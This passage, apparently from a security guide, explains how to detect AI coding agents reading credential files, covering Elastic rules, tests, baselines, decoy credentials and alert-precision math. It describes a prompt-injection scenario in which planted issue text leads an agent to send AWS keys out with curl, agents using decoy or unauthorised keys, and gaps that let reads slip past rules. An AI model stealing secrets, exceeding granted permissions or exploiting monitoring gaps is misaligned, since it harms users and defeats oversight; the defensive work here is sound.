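  condition: from_agent and secret_file and not public_file and not 1 of *_use
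level: high
```

The last two exclusions pair each program with its own files. They use the program's full path because an agent could copy `cat` to a new file named `aws`. The right path depends on the installation, so the author should copy it from a real event. For the other credential files in the top tier, the author would add each path along with the program that normally reads it.

The severity should reflect both the tier and the likelihood of disclosure. Elastic's rules also have a numerical risk score, but it seems to add little to the severity level. *Attempted Private Key Access* pairs low severity with a score of 21, and the other Elastic rules discussed here pair medium with 47, high with 73 and critical with 99, so the scores look like standard values for each level rather than estimates from data.

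*Attempted Private Key Access* also shows how much the choice of program matters. It searches program launches on Windows for access to private keys. It runs once an hour and is a "building block" rule, meaning it mainly supplies evidence for other rules. Elastic rates this rule low but rates an AI tool's access to credential files high. That seems reasonable, since many ordinary programs handle private keys but few send what they read to a language model.

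Several reads close together may deserve a higher severity than one. Elastic says that a process opening multiple sensitive files in a short period is usually a stronger signal than a single access. Its sample query looks for a program that starts and then opens three such files within a minute. An agent that has been running for hours wouldn't match, so a rule for agents should count files per session, without requiring a recent start. Similarly, a detection.fyi rule for Visual Studio Code and Cursor matches when a process descended from the editor opens at least two distinct sensitive files.

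Searches are worth a separate rule because a command can read a credential file without naming it. Elastic's *Potential Credential Discovery via Recursive Grep* (2026) detects `grep` commands that search folders for passwords, keys or paths such as `.env` and `.aws`. It requires three different commands within a minute before alerting, to avoid alerts on one-off searches. A single broad search of Dana's home directory could therefore return every key in it without triggering the rule.

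The author should also attach investigation steps, so that the analyst on duty doesn't have to work out the purpose of the rule. Elastic's guide asks whether the company has authorised the tool, which files it opened, whether it went through several sensitive folders, and whether the same machine has other alerts. An alert with a session identifier can include more useful links:

- the user's request and the tool call that led to the read
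- the program that opened the file, and whether its output went to the model
- other credential files opened in the same session
- network connections and uploads after the read

### Testing with dummy files

A test shouldn't use a real secret, because a successful test exposes the file's contents to the model. But the rules match paths, so the dummy files need to be in realistic locations. It's easiest to use a separate account on a test machine, with its own `.aws` and `.ssh` folders. The AWS file can contain made-up keys, and `ssh-keygen` can create a private key that no server accepts.

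The tests should include actions that must not raise an alert. For Claude Code on a Mac with the rules above, the expected results are:

| Test | Agent's log | File events |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool opens `~/.aws/credentials` | Alert | Alert |
| The same tool opens a symbolic link to that file | Alert | Alert |
| The agent runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials` | Alert, medium | Alert |
| The agent runs a Python script that builds the path from parts | No alert | Alert |
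| The tester refuses the agent's request to read the file | Alert | No alert |
| The agent runs `aws configure get aws_secret_access_key` | Alert | No alert |
| The agent runs `aws sts get-caller-identity` | No alert | No alert |
| The file-reading tool opens `~/.ssh/id_ed25519.pub` | No alert | No alert |
| The same tool opens `known_hosts`, then a private key | Alert for the key | Alert for the key |
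| The tester runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials` in another terminal | No alert | No alert |

When the agent runs `aws sts get-caller-identity`, the AWS CLI has to open the file to use the made-up keys, even though AWS will reject them. The agent may refuse to read a credential file, even a dummy one. If it does, the rule hasn't been tested, and the tester should explain that the file contains no real secret and try again.

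If an expected alert doesn't appear, the next step is to look for the raw event. Elastic recommends testing its Linux rule by running `cat` on a non-production token file and checking that an event with the action `opened-file` reaches the SIEM. If the event arrives with a different action name, the rule's author has to change the query. If no event arrives, the problem is in the sensor or the forwarding.

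A team should repeat the tests after each major update of the agent or sensor. An update can rename a program or move it to a new folder, and the rule would then fail silently.

### Elastic's prebuilt rule

Elastic published the rule *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* in December 2025, and the version updated in September 2026 was still close to the original. Elastic rates the rule as high severity, with a risk score of 73. It runs every five minutes and searches the previous nine minutes, so consecutive searches overlap and an event is less likely to fall between them.

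The query's main conditions are that a program successfully opened, created or changed a file, that the program's name is on a list of AI tools, and that the file's name is on a list of sensitive files. If Claude Code's file-reading tool opens `~/.aws/credentials` on Dana's Mac, the event should match because the program is named `claude` and the file is named `credentials`.

The rule would fail three of the tests above on the same Mac. When the agent runs `cat` or the Python script, the program's name is no longer `claude`, so the event doesn't match. In the SSH folder test, the rule misses private keys because its query doesn't include them, even though its description mentions `.ssh/id_*`. The query does include `known_hosts`, so an agent can trigger a high-severity alert just by opening the list of known servers.

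The check on the program's name is a bigger problem for other agents. Codex normally reads files by running shell commands, so the query would miss most of its reads even though `codex` is on the list. Gemini CLI runs under Node, which isn't on the list.

On Linux, the rule can't detect reads. According to Elastic's description, the sensor supplies only creation events there, and access events are "not yet implemented". The rule is still labeled for Linux, so a team that judged its coverage by labels would overestimate it.

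A rule author who starts from Elastic's query should make these changes:

| Gap | Correction |
|---|---|
| No private SSH keys | Match everything in `.ssh` except the public files |
| `known_hosts` at high severity | Keep the event without an alert |
| Only the agent's own process | Match every process that descends from the agent |
| No reads on Linux | Use Linux audit or an eBPF sensor |
| File names without folders | Match full, resolved paths |
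| No `.env`, `.npmrc` or `.kube/config` | Add them by tier, after checking that the sensor reports their opens |
| Reads and changes in one rule | Put changes to shell startup files in a separate rule |

Matching file names without checking their folders can cause false alarms. If an agent creates a test file called `credentials` in a project, the event meets all three conditions even though no secret is involved. Shell startup files such as `.zshrc` are on Elastic's list because an attacker can add commands that run at the next login. An analyst would investigate that threat differently from an attempt to read a key.

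Elastic has improved the rule since its release, though mostly in other respects. The September query has the same list of sensitive files as the January 2026 version, but it includes more agents, such as Windsurf, OpenCode and Goose, and ignores capitalisation in program names. It also has a broader exclusion for `Local State`, a settings file that many Windows desktop applications keep in their own folders. The January exclusion covered only Claude's copy. `ssh` and `aws` require the same distinction between a program's own files and other people's secrets.

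Elastic's customers may have more protection than this rule provides. The query that checks for agents' descendant processes excludes alerts from two other rules, "Suspicious Credential Access via GenAI Tool" and "Credential Access via GenAI Tool Descendant". Judging by their names, Elastic's endpoint software has rules that cover descendant processes. A company that uses the software should run the same tests to find out what those rules catch.

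The Linux audit rule has nearly the opposite gap. It covers the root account's files rather than Dana's, and its list of programs includes `cat`, `python`, `node` and `bun`, but not `claude` or `codex`. The rule would match an agent running as root that used `cat` to read `/root/.aws/credentials`, but not Claude Code opening the same file with its own tool under the program name `claude`.

That rule also depends on two lists of paths that don't fully match. The audit rules list the files whose reads the kernel records, and the query selects which of those records raise an alert. The query includes AWS's token cache in `/root/.aws/sso/cache`, but the audit rules don't, so reading the cache creates no record and raises no alert. Generating both lists from a single file of paths can prevent this kind of mismatch.

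## Alerting on departures from normal use

Alerting on every read works for files that an agent rarely needs, but works badly for `.env` files. Elastic expects agents to read them constantly because they hold an application's connection settings. If Dana's agent opens her project's `.env` several times a day, and hundreds of colleagues have agents that do the same, analysts will soon close those alerts without looking at them. The alternative is to log every read but alert only on unusual ones, such as a read of another project's `.env` or sudden reads of twenty secret files in a row.

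The case for alerting on departures from normal use is strongest when a company has already accepted that its model provider will receive some secrets. Under a fixed list, each disclosure to the model counts as an incident. But if most `.env` files hold passwords for test databases, the company may reasonably decide that this exposure does little harm. Its main worry is then theft, which tends to look different from ordinary work. A thief usually wants many secrets, has to move them off the machine, and then uses them from somewhere else.

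### Counting reads against a baseline

A baseline is the measured normal level of an activity for a machine, user or agent. Elastic searches its hook logs for agents that opened `.env` files, `.pem` files (which hold keys or certificates) and files named `credentials`, then counts the reads by user, machine and path. This version counts them by hour instead:

```esql
FROM logs-ai_hooks-*
| WHERE ai_hooks.hook_event_name == "beforeReadFile"
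| WHERE ai_hooks.file_path RLIKE ".*(\\.env|\\.pem|/credentials(\\.[^./]+)?)"
| STATS secret_reads = COUNT(*)
    BY hour = DATE_TRUNC(1 hour, @timestamp), ai_hooks.host, ai_hooks.user
| SORT secret_reads DESC
| LIMIT 10000
```

Elastic's script also runs after each successful tool call, so without the first condition, one read could be counted twice. The limit is needed because the query language returns only 1,000 rows by default. The busiest hours are sorted to the top, so cutting the results off at 1,000 rows would drop the quiet hours and make the baseline too high.

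The last part of the path pattern matches `credentials` only as a complete file name, with or without an extension. Elastic found that a looser pattern also matched project and plan files whose paths contained the word. The query still misses `.env.local`, private SSH keys and anything the agent reads with `cat`, and it counts harmless `.pem` files such as public certificates.

Elastic gives the example of a machine that normally reads credential files about four times a day. Twenty reads in an hour, of files outside the working repository, would be worth investigating. These numbers are only illustrative, and Elastic hasn't published an average for its fleet, so each team has to measure its own. To identify reads outside the repository, a team also needs the agent's working directory, which Elastic's script doesn't copy to the top level of each log line.

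An alert threshold that assumes reads are independent would probably be too low. Four reads in an eight-hour day is an average of 0.5 an hour. At that rate, independent reads would produce an hour with five or more about once in 6,000 hours, or three years of work. But an agent's reads come in bursts. An agent asked to rename one setting across a repository with six services could open six `.env` files within a minute. It's safer to base the threshold on the user's own busiest hours, for example by alerting when the reads in an hour exceed both the highest hourly count of the past 30 days and a fixed minimum of ten.

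### First occurrence

A first-occurrence rule checks only whether something has happened before, not how often. Elastic's *New terms rules* describes the company's version, which can combine up to three fields and alerts when a combination has not appeared within a set period of history.

Elastic's rule for Python programs that open credential files on Macs uses two fields, the machine and the file path, and a history of seven days. Every five minutes, the rule searches the most recent events for files opened by a program whose name begins with `python`. It pairs each path with its machine and alerts on any pair that is missing from the previous week. Elastic wrote it to catch malicious scripts, compromised packages and booby-trapped model files, so it doesn't match `claude` or `cat`. A version for agents could look like this:

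```text
query:    event.category:file and event.action:open
          and agent_session:* and file.path:*/.aws/credentials
fields:   user.name, process.name, file.path
history:  30 days
```

The look-back window covers only the most recent days, so old reads drop out of it. With a seven-day window, an agent that opens the file every day triggers only one alert, while an agent that opens it every two weeks triggers an alert each time. A developer who returns from a two-week holiday also has no history in the window. Elastic links windows of up to seven days to more false positives from infrequent events and recommends 30 to 90 days for detecting truly rare ones, although longer windows make searches slower.

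The choice of fields matters at least as much. Elastic's Python rule doesn't consider which script opened the file. If Dana's copy of the AWS command-line tool runs under Python, her daily deployments keep the pair in the history, and a poisoned Python package can read the same file without triggering an alert. Elastic notes that automation scripts built on the `paramiko` and `fabric` libraries read SSH keys, which would create the same gap for those files.

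A first-occurrence rule also treats as normal anything it has already recorded. If an attacker caused the first read and an analyst closed the alert as harmless, the next theft of the same kind would raise no alert.

### Sequences of events

A read is easier to judge when the rule also covers what follows it. Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* alerts when an AI tool starts an encoding or compression command, such as `base64`, `tar` or `zip`, and a connection to a public address follows within 30 seconds. Elastic reasons that legitimate AI workflows rarely encode data before sending it, but gives no figures.

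The rule would miss many credential thefts. It has no step for reading a credential file, and both of its events must come from the same process. If an agent packed the keys with `tar` and sent them with `curl`, the rule wouldn't match because the two commands run as separate processes. It would probably match a short Python program that did both.

A rule for credential files could start with the read and join the events by agent session:

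```eql
sequence by host.id, agent_session with maxspan=5m
  [file where event.action == "open" and
     file.path like~ "*/.aws/credentials" and
     process.executable != "/usr/local/aws-cli/aws"]
  [any where
     (event.category == "process" and event.type == "start" and
      process.name in ("base64", "gzip", "tar", "zip"))
     or
     (event.category == "network" and
      not destination.domain like~ ("*.anthropic.com", "*.amazonaws.com"))]
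```

The last condition needs a longer list of familiar destinations, or a history of them. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) uses both. It alerts when an AI tool on a Mac connects for the first time to a domain that isn't on a long list of exceptions. The list includes `github.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.amazonaws.com`, where an attacker can also open an account and store stolen data. Tracebit's *Detecting CI/CD supply chain attacks with canary credentials* lists s1ngularity among the attacks that sent secrets out through GitHub, so Elastic's rule would have ignored that destination.

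Removing GitHub from the exceptions would hardly help, because developers and their agents connect to it all day. The domain name is the same whether they push to the company's repository or upload to an attacker's. Elastic's rule also checks the connecting program's name, and `curl` isn't on its list. A connection to a bare IP address has no domain name, so it needs its own condition in either rule.

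### The same key at a new address

If a thief uses a stolen key from another computer, the best evidence is in the cloud provider's log. AWS's log, CloudTrail, records the key's ID and the network address for each request it covers. Elastic's *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key First Seen from Source IP* (2026) alerts when a key is used from an address that it hasn't been used from in the previous ten days. It covers only long-term keys, which work until somebody disables them. Elastic warns that travel, VPNs and new build machines will also trigger it. Elastic's *AWS Access Token Used from Multiple Addresses* looks for a token used from several addresses at around the same time, and gives more weight to cases where the client programs or cities also differ.

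Linking this alert to the read on Dana's laptop takes some work, because the file event contains a path but no key ID. Elastic's rule *AWS IAM Long-Term Access Key Correlated with Elevated Detection Alerts* (2026) raises the priority when the new-address alert occurs alongside another alert of at least medium severity. The rule's description refers to alerts that share a key, but its query groups alerts by network address. The laptop alert would have Dana's address or none, and the AWS alert would have the thief's, so the rule wouldn't link them.

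The missing link is a table of which keys belong to which user. A key's ID isn't secret, so an administrator can export the IDs from AWS without touching the secret half:

```sql
SELECT r.time AS read_time, r.user, c.time AS use_time, c.source_ip
FROM agent_credential_reads AS r
JOIN key_owners AS k ON k.user = r.user
JOIN cloudtrail AS c ON c.access_key_id = k.access_key_id
WHERE c.time BETWEEN r.time AND r.time + INTERVAL '7 days'
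  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM cloudtrail AS p
    WHERE p.access_key_id = c.access_key_id
      AND p.source_ip = c.source_ip
      AND p.time BETWEEN r.time - INTERVAL '30 days' AND r.time);
```

The query allows a week because a thief may not use the key at once. A quick thief could still do damage before the query returns anything, since CloudTrail usually takes several minutes to deliver an event. Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials* also points out that CloudTrail doesn't record downloads of individual files from AWS's S3 storage unless the company has turned on "data events". Without them, a thief who already knew the name of a storage bucket could download everything in it without appearing in the results.

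### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a planted secret with no legitimate use, so a rule can treat any use of it as suspicious without a baseline. For AWS keys, the rule is a single condition. Trend Micro gives a CloudTrail filter of this form, in which the administrator enters the decoy's ID:

```text
{ $.userIdentity.accessKeyId = "AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE" }
```

GitGuardian's *Honeytokens on the developer workstation* recommends placing decoy credentials where malware already looks, including `.env` files, `~/.aws/credentials` and the GitHub command-line tool's settings folder. GitGuardian, which sells decoys, says that attackers' software very often automatically tests the keys it finds, which sets off the alert.

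Tracebit, another seller, recommends giving each machine its own decoy, so that the alert identifies the laptop. It also recommends that the decoy's permissions explicitly deny every action, because if none are attached, another policy could still grant access. On an engineer's machine, the decoy shouldn't be the default profile, or ordinary AWS commands will use it. An attacker can also work out the AWS account number from the key's ID without contacting AWS, and compare it with accounts known to issue decoys, so Tracebit suggests that a decoy from the company's own account may be more plausible.

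None of this detects a read. A team could put a decoy in a separate file and alert whenever a program opens it, but agents would set off many false alerts. When an agent searches Dana's home directory for the name of a setting, it opens the decoy along with everything else. In *New Features*, written for Tracebit, Smith (2026) says that coding agents "read everything they can reach, including canaries" (another name for decoys).

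Decoy MCP servers can also raise false alerts if the developer's own agent connects to them. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* (2026) introduces a fake server entry for an agent's configuration file. The decoy can raise an alert when an agent connects or only when the agent calls one of the server's tools. Thinkst recommends the second option for companies that already use MCP. *Plant honeytokens* advises listing the entry as disabled in Claude Code's settings so that the developer's own agent doesn't connect. Disabling MCP connections may not always stop an agent from reaching the server. In Thinkst's demonstration, company policy had disabled MCP in Visual Studio Code, but the agent read the configuration file and contacted the server with `curl`.

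Alerting on use is more reliable, though a legitimate agent can also use a decoy. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) ran agents against a mock records service with a decoy key on its debug page. In a single run with a small model (4 billion parameters), a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched the debug page, used the decoy instead and lost its access. In another run, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and did not use it. Ghifiardi concludes that use of a decoy is a strong but not conclusive signal.

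Ghifiardi's other tests suggest that a decoy's position matters a lot. When decoys sat beside a page that leaked the real key, an attacking agent ignored them and exported the records in six requests. When Ghifiardi replaced the leaked key with a decoy, the attacker used the decoy in 19 of 20 sessions. Smith reports that 95.9% of attacking agents that gained administrator control in Tracebit's AWS test environment had triggered a decoy before their first critical action. Tracebit chose the environment and sells the decoys, so its figure is probably close to a best case.

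On a developer's laptop, the equivalent of the debug page is `~/.aws/credentials`. Anyone who steals that file also gets any decoy profile placed next to Dana's real one. If a thief picks one key at random from *m* real keys and *k* decoys, *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives the chance of hitting a decoy, and so of an alert, as *k*/(*m* + *k*). With one real key, one decoy gives a chance of 1/2 and three decoys give 3/4. The estimate fails if the thief can tell which key is real, and the label `default` is a fairly good clue. A thief who tries every key will eventually use a decoy.

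Tracebit also lets a company list its approved agents, so that alerts show whether one was involved, and configures those agents to avoid decoys. That should reduce false alarms, but an approved agent that follows planted instructions still counts as approved. If the configuration identifies the decoy keys, an attacker who controls the agent may be able to use that information too.

### The deployment example under each method

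Suppose Dana's `~/.aws/credentials` holds her real key as the default profile and a decoy profile called `prod-admin`. On Monday she asks the agent to repair the deployment script, and it opens the file with `cat`. On Thursday she asks for a summary of open issues, and text planted in one of them leads the agent to open the file with `cat` again and send it to an unknown server with `curl`.

| Method | Monday's repair | Thursday's theft |
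|---|---|---|
| Count against a baseline | No alert, because there is only one read | No alert, for the same reason |
| First occurrence | Alert, if the agent hasn't used `cat` on the file within the window | No alert, because Monday's read is in the history |
| Sequence | No alert, unless the script compresses files | Alert when `curl` connects |
| Key at a new address | No alert if Dana's address is unchanged | Alert if the thief uses her key and CloudTrail records it |
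| Decoy credential | Alert only if the agent tries `prod-admin` | Alert if the thief tries `prod-admin` |

Counting the credential files an agent opens can miss a theft that matters, because one key is enough to do serious damage. Counting is better suited to detecting broad searches, like the one in the s1ngularity attack, which can open dozens of files.

The first-occurrence rule alerts on Monday's harmless request, which an analyst would probably close, correctly, and then misses Thursday's theft. A longer window would make it more likely to miss the theft. Adding the project as a field wouldn't help here, since Dana could easily make both requests in the same repository.

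The sequence rule does best, but the connection that triggers it may already be carrying the keys, so it can only limit what the thief does next. It can also raise false alarms. Many deployment scripts compress the application with `tar` or `gzip` before uploading it, so testing a repaired script could match the encoding step within minutes of the read. A team could require both encoding and an unfamiliar destination, but the rule would then miss Thursday's theft, in which `curl` sent the file unencoded.

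Monday's task gives the agent a reason to use the decoy. The deployment has failed with a permission error, and the file contains a second profile, `prod-admin`, whose name suggests that it has more permissions. An agent trying to finish the task might well use it. The alert would be useful even without an attack, because if `prod-admin` had been real, the agent would have deployed with administrator rights that Dana never gave it, much as GPT-5.6 Sol used tokens that nobody had authorised it to move.

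### When the prompt changes the behaviour

Hernández and Lo Prete object to the idea of a baseline for agents. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt. They compare agents to interactive users and argue that the range of legitimate behaviour is very broad by design. Conventional monitoring relies on a program's code to limit what it will do, so that a team can learn its normal behaviour and alert on deviations.

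Security teams also keep baselines for people, but a person's job changes slowly, while an agent can switch to an unrelated task within a minute.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) supports the objection. It tests ways to find unapproved agents on company computers, and in one test an agent and an ordinary script run the same commands in the same shell. The paper argues that a rule based only on behaviour must flag both or neither. Similarly, the Monday and Thursday reads of `~/.aws/credentials` are identical events, so no history of reads can separate them. Sequence rules and cloud logs do better because they add information about where the secret went.

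The objection is weaker for an agent with a single job. *TraceAegis* (2025) compares an agent's actions with learned patterns of normal execution. Its tests include an agent that sorts patients at a clinic, and on its own benchmark it outperformed several general-purpose language models at spotting anomalies. A company could probably build a useful baseline for an agent that only runs nightly deployments. Building one for Dana's coding agent is harder, and three ordinary changes show where it would fail.

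*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested how well detectors recognise attacked agent sessions when the task is unfamiliar. It scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector that used only metadata, such as tool names and the length of responses, scored 0.898 when the test included tasks from the training data but 0.640 when every task was new, because it had largely learned the tasks instead of the attacks.

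Adding the text of the arguments and responses raised the score on new tasks to 0.891, but those responses can contain secrets. The score may also be too high, because the attacked sessions all came from one model and the harmless ones from eight, so a detector could have learned differences between models. Zavrak's detectors were also trained on labelled attacks, which a company's baseline wouldn't have.

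A new project disrupts some credential-file rules more than others. A count of reads outside the working directory adjusts well, because the directory changes with the project. A first-occurrence rule will fire on every new `.env` path, but it can miss unusual reads of `~/.aws/credentials`, because that path is the same in every project. Once the deployment project has made the read normal, a documentation project with no need for AWS can open the file without an alert. Adding the project to the rule's fields would fix this, but the rule would then fire each time an agent first opens the file in a new project.

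A new employee has no history, so every read is a first occurrence and there is no baseline for a count to exceed. Elastic suggests exceptions for expected new employees, which would reduce alerts but also leave their laptops less monitored in the weeks when they install the most software and know the least about company practice. A better stopgap is to use the team's count threshold and a fixed list for keys until the employee has enough history. A decoy works from the first day if one is installed.

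Elastic warns that vendors release agent updates quickly and that the records their hooks produce change as well. If an update makes an agent read files through the shell instead of its own tool, a count that relies on the path field drops towards zero. The rule then stops working without an error, because a low count never triggers an alert. If the update renames the program, a first-occurrence rule that includes the program's name will fire on every laptop whose agent opens a listed file that day. Elastic's Python rule creates at most 100 alerts per run, so on a large fleet a similar rule could reach its limit and omit the alert for a real theft.

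The usual remedy is to record the agent's version with each event and start a new baseline when the version changes. But if updates arrive every week or two, the team never collects enough data for a 30-day baseline. It could keep the old history for fields that the update didn't affect, but someone would have to identify those fields after each update. A fixed alert avoids that work for private keys and cloud credentials, where a single read matters and legitimate reads should be rare. The baseline is more useful for `.env` files, because a fixed alert would fire on nearly every task.

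## How many alerts are false, and how to reduce them

A team can alert on every read of a listed file or only on unusual reads. The choice depends largely on how many harmless reads each policy would flag, and nobody has published those figures for coding agents. The closest evidence is a week of telemetry from a security vendor and two statements from Elastic that seem to contradict each other.

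### Published figures on agents and credential alerts

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of Windows telemetry from June 2026. Credential access rules accounted for 56.2% of blocked actions by AI agents or programs they had started, and execution rules for 28.8%, counted by unique machines.

Sophos gives these figures as shares of an unknown total, without the number of machines or a false-positive rate. The shares also depend on which rules the company has set to block. Among its silent rules, which record an event without stopping it, evasion accounted for 38.5% of hits, command and control for 34.0%, and credential access for at most a tenth.

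Much of the credential activity involved browsers rather than files such as `~/.aws/credentials`. One rule, which detects programs that decrypt a browser's saved data, produced 42.6% of the credential-access hits. In Sophos's example, Claude Code used a browser-control add-on that ran PowerShell to decrypt the data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but thinks the rule was right to fire. In another case, Claude Code was running with a flag that skips permission prompts. It closed the browser's processes and then ran a Python script, `decrypt_wp_pass.py`, which accessed the browser's credential stores. Sophos doesn't say whether this activity was malicious.

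The telemetry therefore shows that agents trigger credential rules, but not how often. Sophos describes the data as a first pass and says the shift towards harmless alerts is not large yet.

Elastic's prebuilt rule treats it as unusual for AI tools to access credential stores. But a different part of the company, the security team that logged Elastic's own agents, expects those agents to read `.env` files constantly.

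Both statements could be true, because the prebuilt rule doesn't list `.env`. Agents may constantly open `.env` files but rarely open AWS keys. The security team's search combines both kinds of file, though, and Elastic hasn't published separate counts. It could produce them from data it already has, and they would help settle the dispute over what deserves an alert.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate rule produces mostly false alerts if the event it detects is rare enough. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains this with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of people, sick or healthy. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, the test finds 99 of the 100 who are sick, but about 10,000 healthy people also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of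 having the disease.

The same formula gives a detection rule's precision, which is the share of its alerts that are true:

```text
precision = (h × d) / (h × d + (1 − h) × f)

h = share of all tool calls that are harmful
d = share of harmful calls that raise an alert
f = share of harmless calls that raise an alert
```

To apply it to credential files, imagine a company about the size of Elastic's deployment:

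| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with an agent | 1,100 | Elastic's deployment |
| Tool calls | 200 per machine per day | Rounded from Elastic's event count |
| Calls that match a list of credential files | 4 per machine per day | Elastic's illustrative figure |
| Harmful reads | 1 a month in the whole company | A guess |
| Harmful reads that raise an alert | 90% | A guess |

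The agents make 220,000 calls a day, and 4,400 of those calls raise a false alert. Over a 30-day month, that means 132,000 false alerts and an average of 0.9 true ones, so about one alert in 147,000 is true.

More than 99.99% of this rule's alerts are false, even though it catches 90% of harmful reads and ignores 98% of harmless calls, which is good by ordinary standards. The term "false-positive rate" can hide this problem, because people use it both for the share of alerts that are false and for the share of harmless calls that raise an alert, which is only 2% here.

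Catching every harmful read would raise precision to only one true alert in 132,000, so the team has to cut false alerts instead. For one alert in ten to be true, it could have only about eight false alerts a month, or one in roughly 800,000 calls. Axelsson reached a less demanding target, one false alarm per 100,000 events, because he assumed two intrusions a day. At that false alarm rate, a detector that caught 70% of intrusions would be right in about 58% of its alarms.

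The number of harmful reads is the least certain assumption, but almost all alerts would be false even with one harmful read a day. At that rate, about one alert in 4,900 would be true, compared with about one in 1.8 million at one harmful read a year.

### What analysts count as false

Axelsson expected a security officer who received mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of places such as power stations and steel mills. Two decades later, *Cry Wolf* (2020), which presents a platform for such experiments, cites research showing that people perform worse when true events are rare and false alarms common, but notes that researchers had published few quantitative experiments on security analysts.

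*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that review a company's alerts, and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One respondent put it at one in 100, and another at 50 in every 200. One interviewee said that 99% of the team's alarms were false, but that they still had to look at them.

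The interviewees distinguished between two kinds of harmless alert. A false alarm is an alert raised when no security-related event took place. For example, one customer sold furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for database attacks because `DROP TABLE` is also a database command. A "benign trigger" is an alert raised when the rule correctly detects the activity it was written to detect, but the organisation has a legitimate reason for that activity. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the reported false positives were benign triggers. This may help explain why analysts in an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues didn't consider false positives a significant problem.

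*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites a study of an operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% were true attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, which are correct matches on activity with a business reason.

When Dana's agent runs `cat ~/.aws/credentials` to repair a deployment script, a team with a fixed list would count the alert as true, while a team looking mainly for theft would count it as a benign trigger. A team has to choose one of these definitions before it can measure precision. The calculations here count only harmful reads as true alerts, which is closer to the second definition.

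### Five ways to reduce the alerts

The effect of each reduction depends on which files make up the 4,400 daily matches. Suppose they divide as follows:

| Match | Number a day |
|---|---|
| `.env` files in the current project | 2,200 |
| Low-value files, such as `known_hosts` | 1,100 |
| Keys and cloud credentials opened by their own tools, such as `ssh` and `aws` | 1,000 |
| `.env` files in other projects | 80 |
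| Keys and cloud credentials opened by any other program | 20 |

These numbers are invented, so a team should replace them with its own. The table below applies the reductions in order. It also assumes that each session with a match has four of them, and that some steps cause the team to miss harmful reads:

| Reduction | False alerts a month | Harmful reads caught | True alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
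| None | 132,000 | 90% | 1 in 147,000 |
| Ignore low-value files | 99,000 | 90% | 1 in 110,000 |
| Exempt each credential's own tool | 69,000 | 90% | 1 in 77,000 |
| Ignore `.env` reads inside the current project | 3,000 | 80% | 1 in 3,750 |
| Raise one alert per session | 750 | 80% | 1 in 940 |
| Review only the top tenth by risk score | 75 | 72% | 1 in 105 |

Ignoring low-value files carries almost no risk. Exempting the tool each credential is meant for is also fairly safe, if another rule covers commands that print the secret.

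The project boundary removes the most alerts, but it's the first step with a serious drawback. If planted text in a repository leads the agent to steal that repository's own `.env` file, the rule won't raise an alert. The table is based on the assumption that such thefts make up one in nine of the harmful reads the rule would otherwise catch. A team can reduce the number missed by listing the projects whose `.env` files hold production secrets and keeping alerts for those.

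Grouping by session combines related alerts without discarding any. If an agent opens six `.env` files to rename a setting, the analyst gets one alert that lists all six. The danger is that new events could join an alert that an analyst has already closed, for example if Dana resumes Monday's session on Thursday and the agent then steals her keys. The system should raise a new alert if the agent later opens a more valuable file or contacts an unfamiliar destination. It should also start a new group after a fixed period, such as a day.

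### Risk scores

The last way to reduce false alerts is risk-based alerting, which scores each alert partly by the other alerts around it so analysts can start with the highest scores. Companies have reported large gains. One said the share of its alerts that were true rose from about 7% to 33%. But such reports don't show whether the method works elsewhere.

Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ran what they describe as the first systematic test. They used eight sets of alerts containing simulated attacks and measured by AUROC how well each method ranked true alerts above false ones:

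| Basis for the ranking | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| The rule's severity | 0.72 |
| Number of alerts for the same machine or address, within a one-minute window | 0.81 |
| Number of different rules triggered there, within a one-hour window | 0.87 |
| Rarity of the alert type, within a one-day window | 0.48 |
| Irregular timing, within a one-day window | 0.57 |
| A weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |

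In the set with the lowest share of true alerts, 44 of 9,186 alerts were true. An analyst who reviewed only the top tenth of the combined ranking would have found 43 of those 44, compared with about 29 on average if the alerts were ranked by severity.

Counting the different rules triggered would also help in the deployment example. Monday's repair triggers only the rule for credential files, but Thursday's theft could also trigger a rule for unfamiliar destinations, which would give it a higher score.

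A credential theft may be harder to rank than the attacks in the test, most of which had several steps. A thief needs only one read, and if the network connection triggers no alert, the theft looks the same as Monday's repair. The table therefore assumes that the top tenth contains 90% of the harmful reads caught so far, rather than the 98% in the best case above, but even 90% could be too high. Seven of the eight sets also came from test environments with simulated users, and Uetz and colleagues describe no coding agents in any of them.

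The best rankings also require waiting about half an hour, because they use alerts from after the event as well as before it. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the combined score fell to 0.75, barely above the score for severity alone. They consider this drop manageable for teams that need immediate results. For credential files, however, most of the benefit would disappear when speed matters most, as in the intrusion that Microsoft disclosed. A team could first rank new alerts by severity, then update the order half an hour later.

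The poor result for rarity doesn't settle whether alerting on unusual reads would work for credential files, because the results were mixed. In some of the test sets, the attack caused most of the alerts (98% in one), so attack alerts were the common ones. Rarity scored 0.99 in the set with 44 true alerts, but only 0.40 in another set where 3% of alerts were true.

### What the reductions achieve

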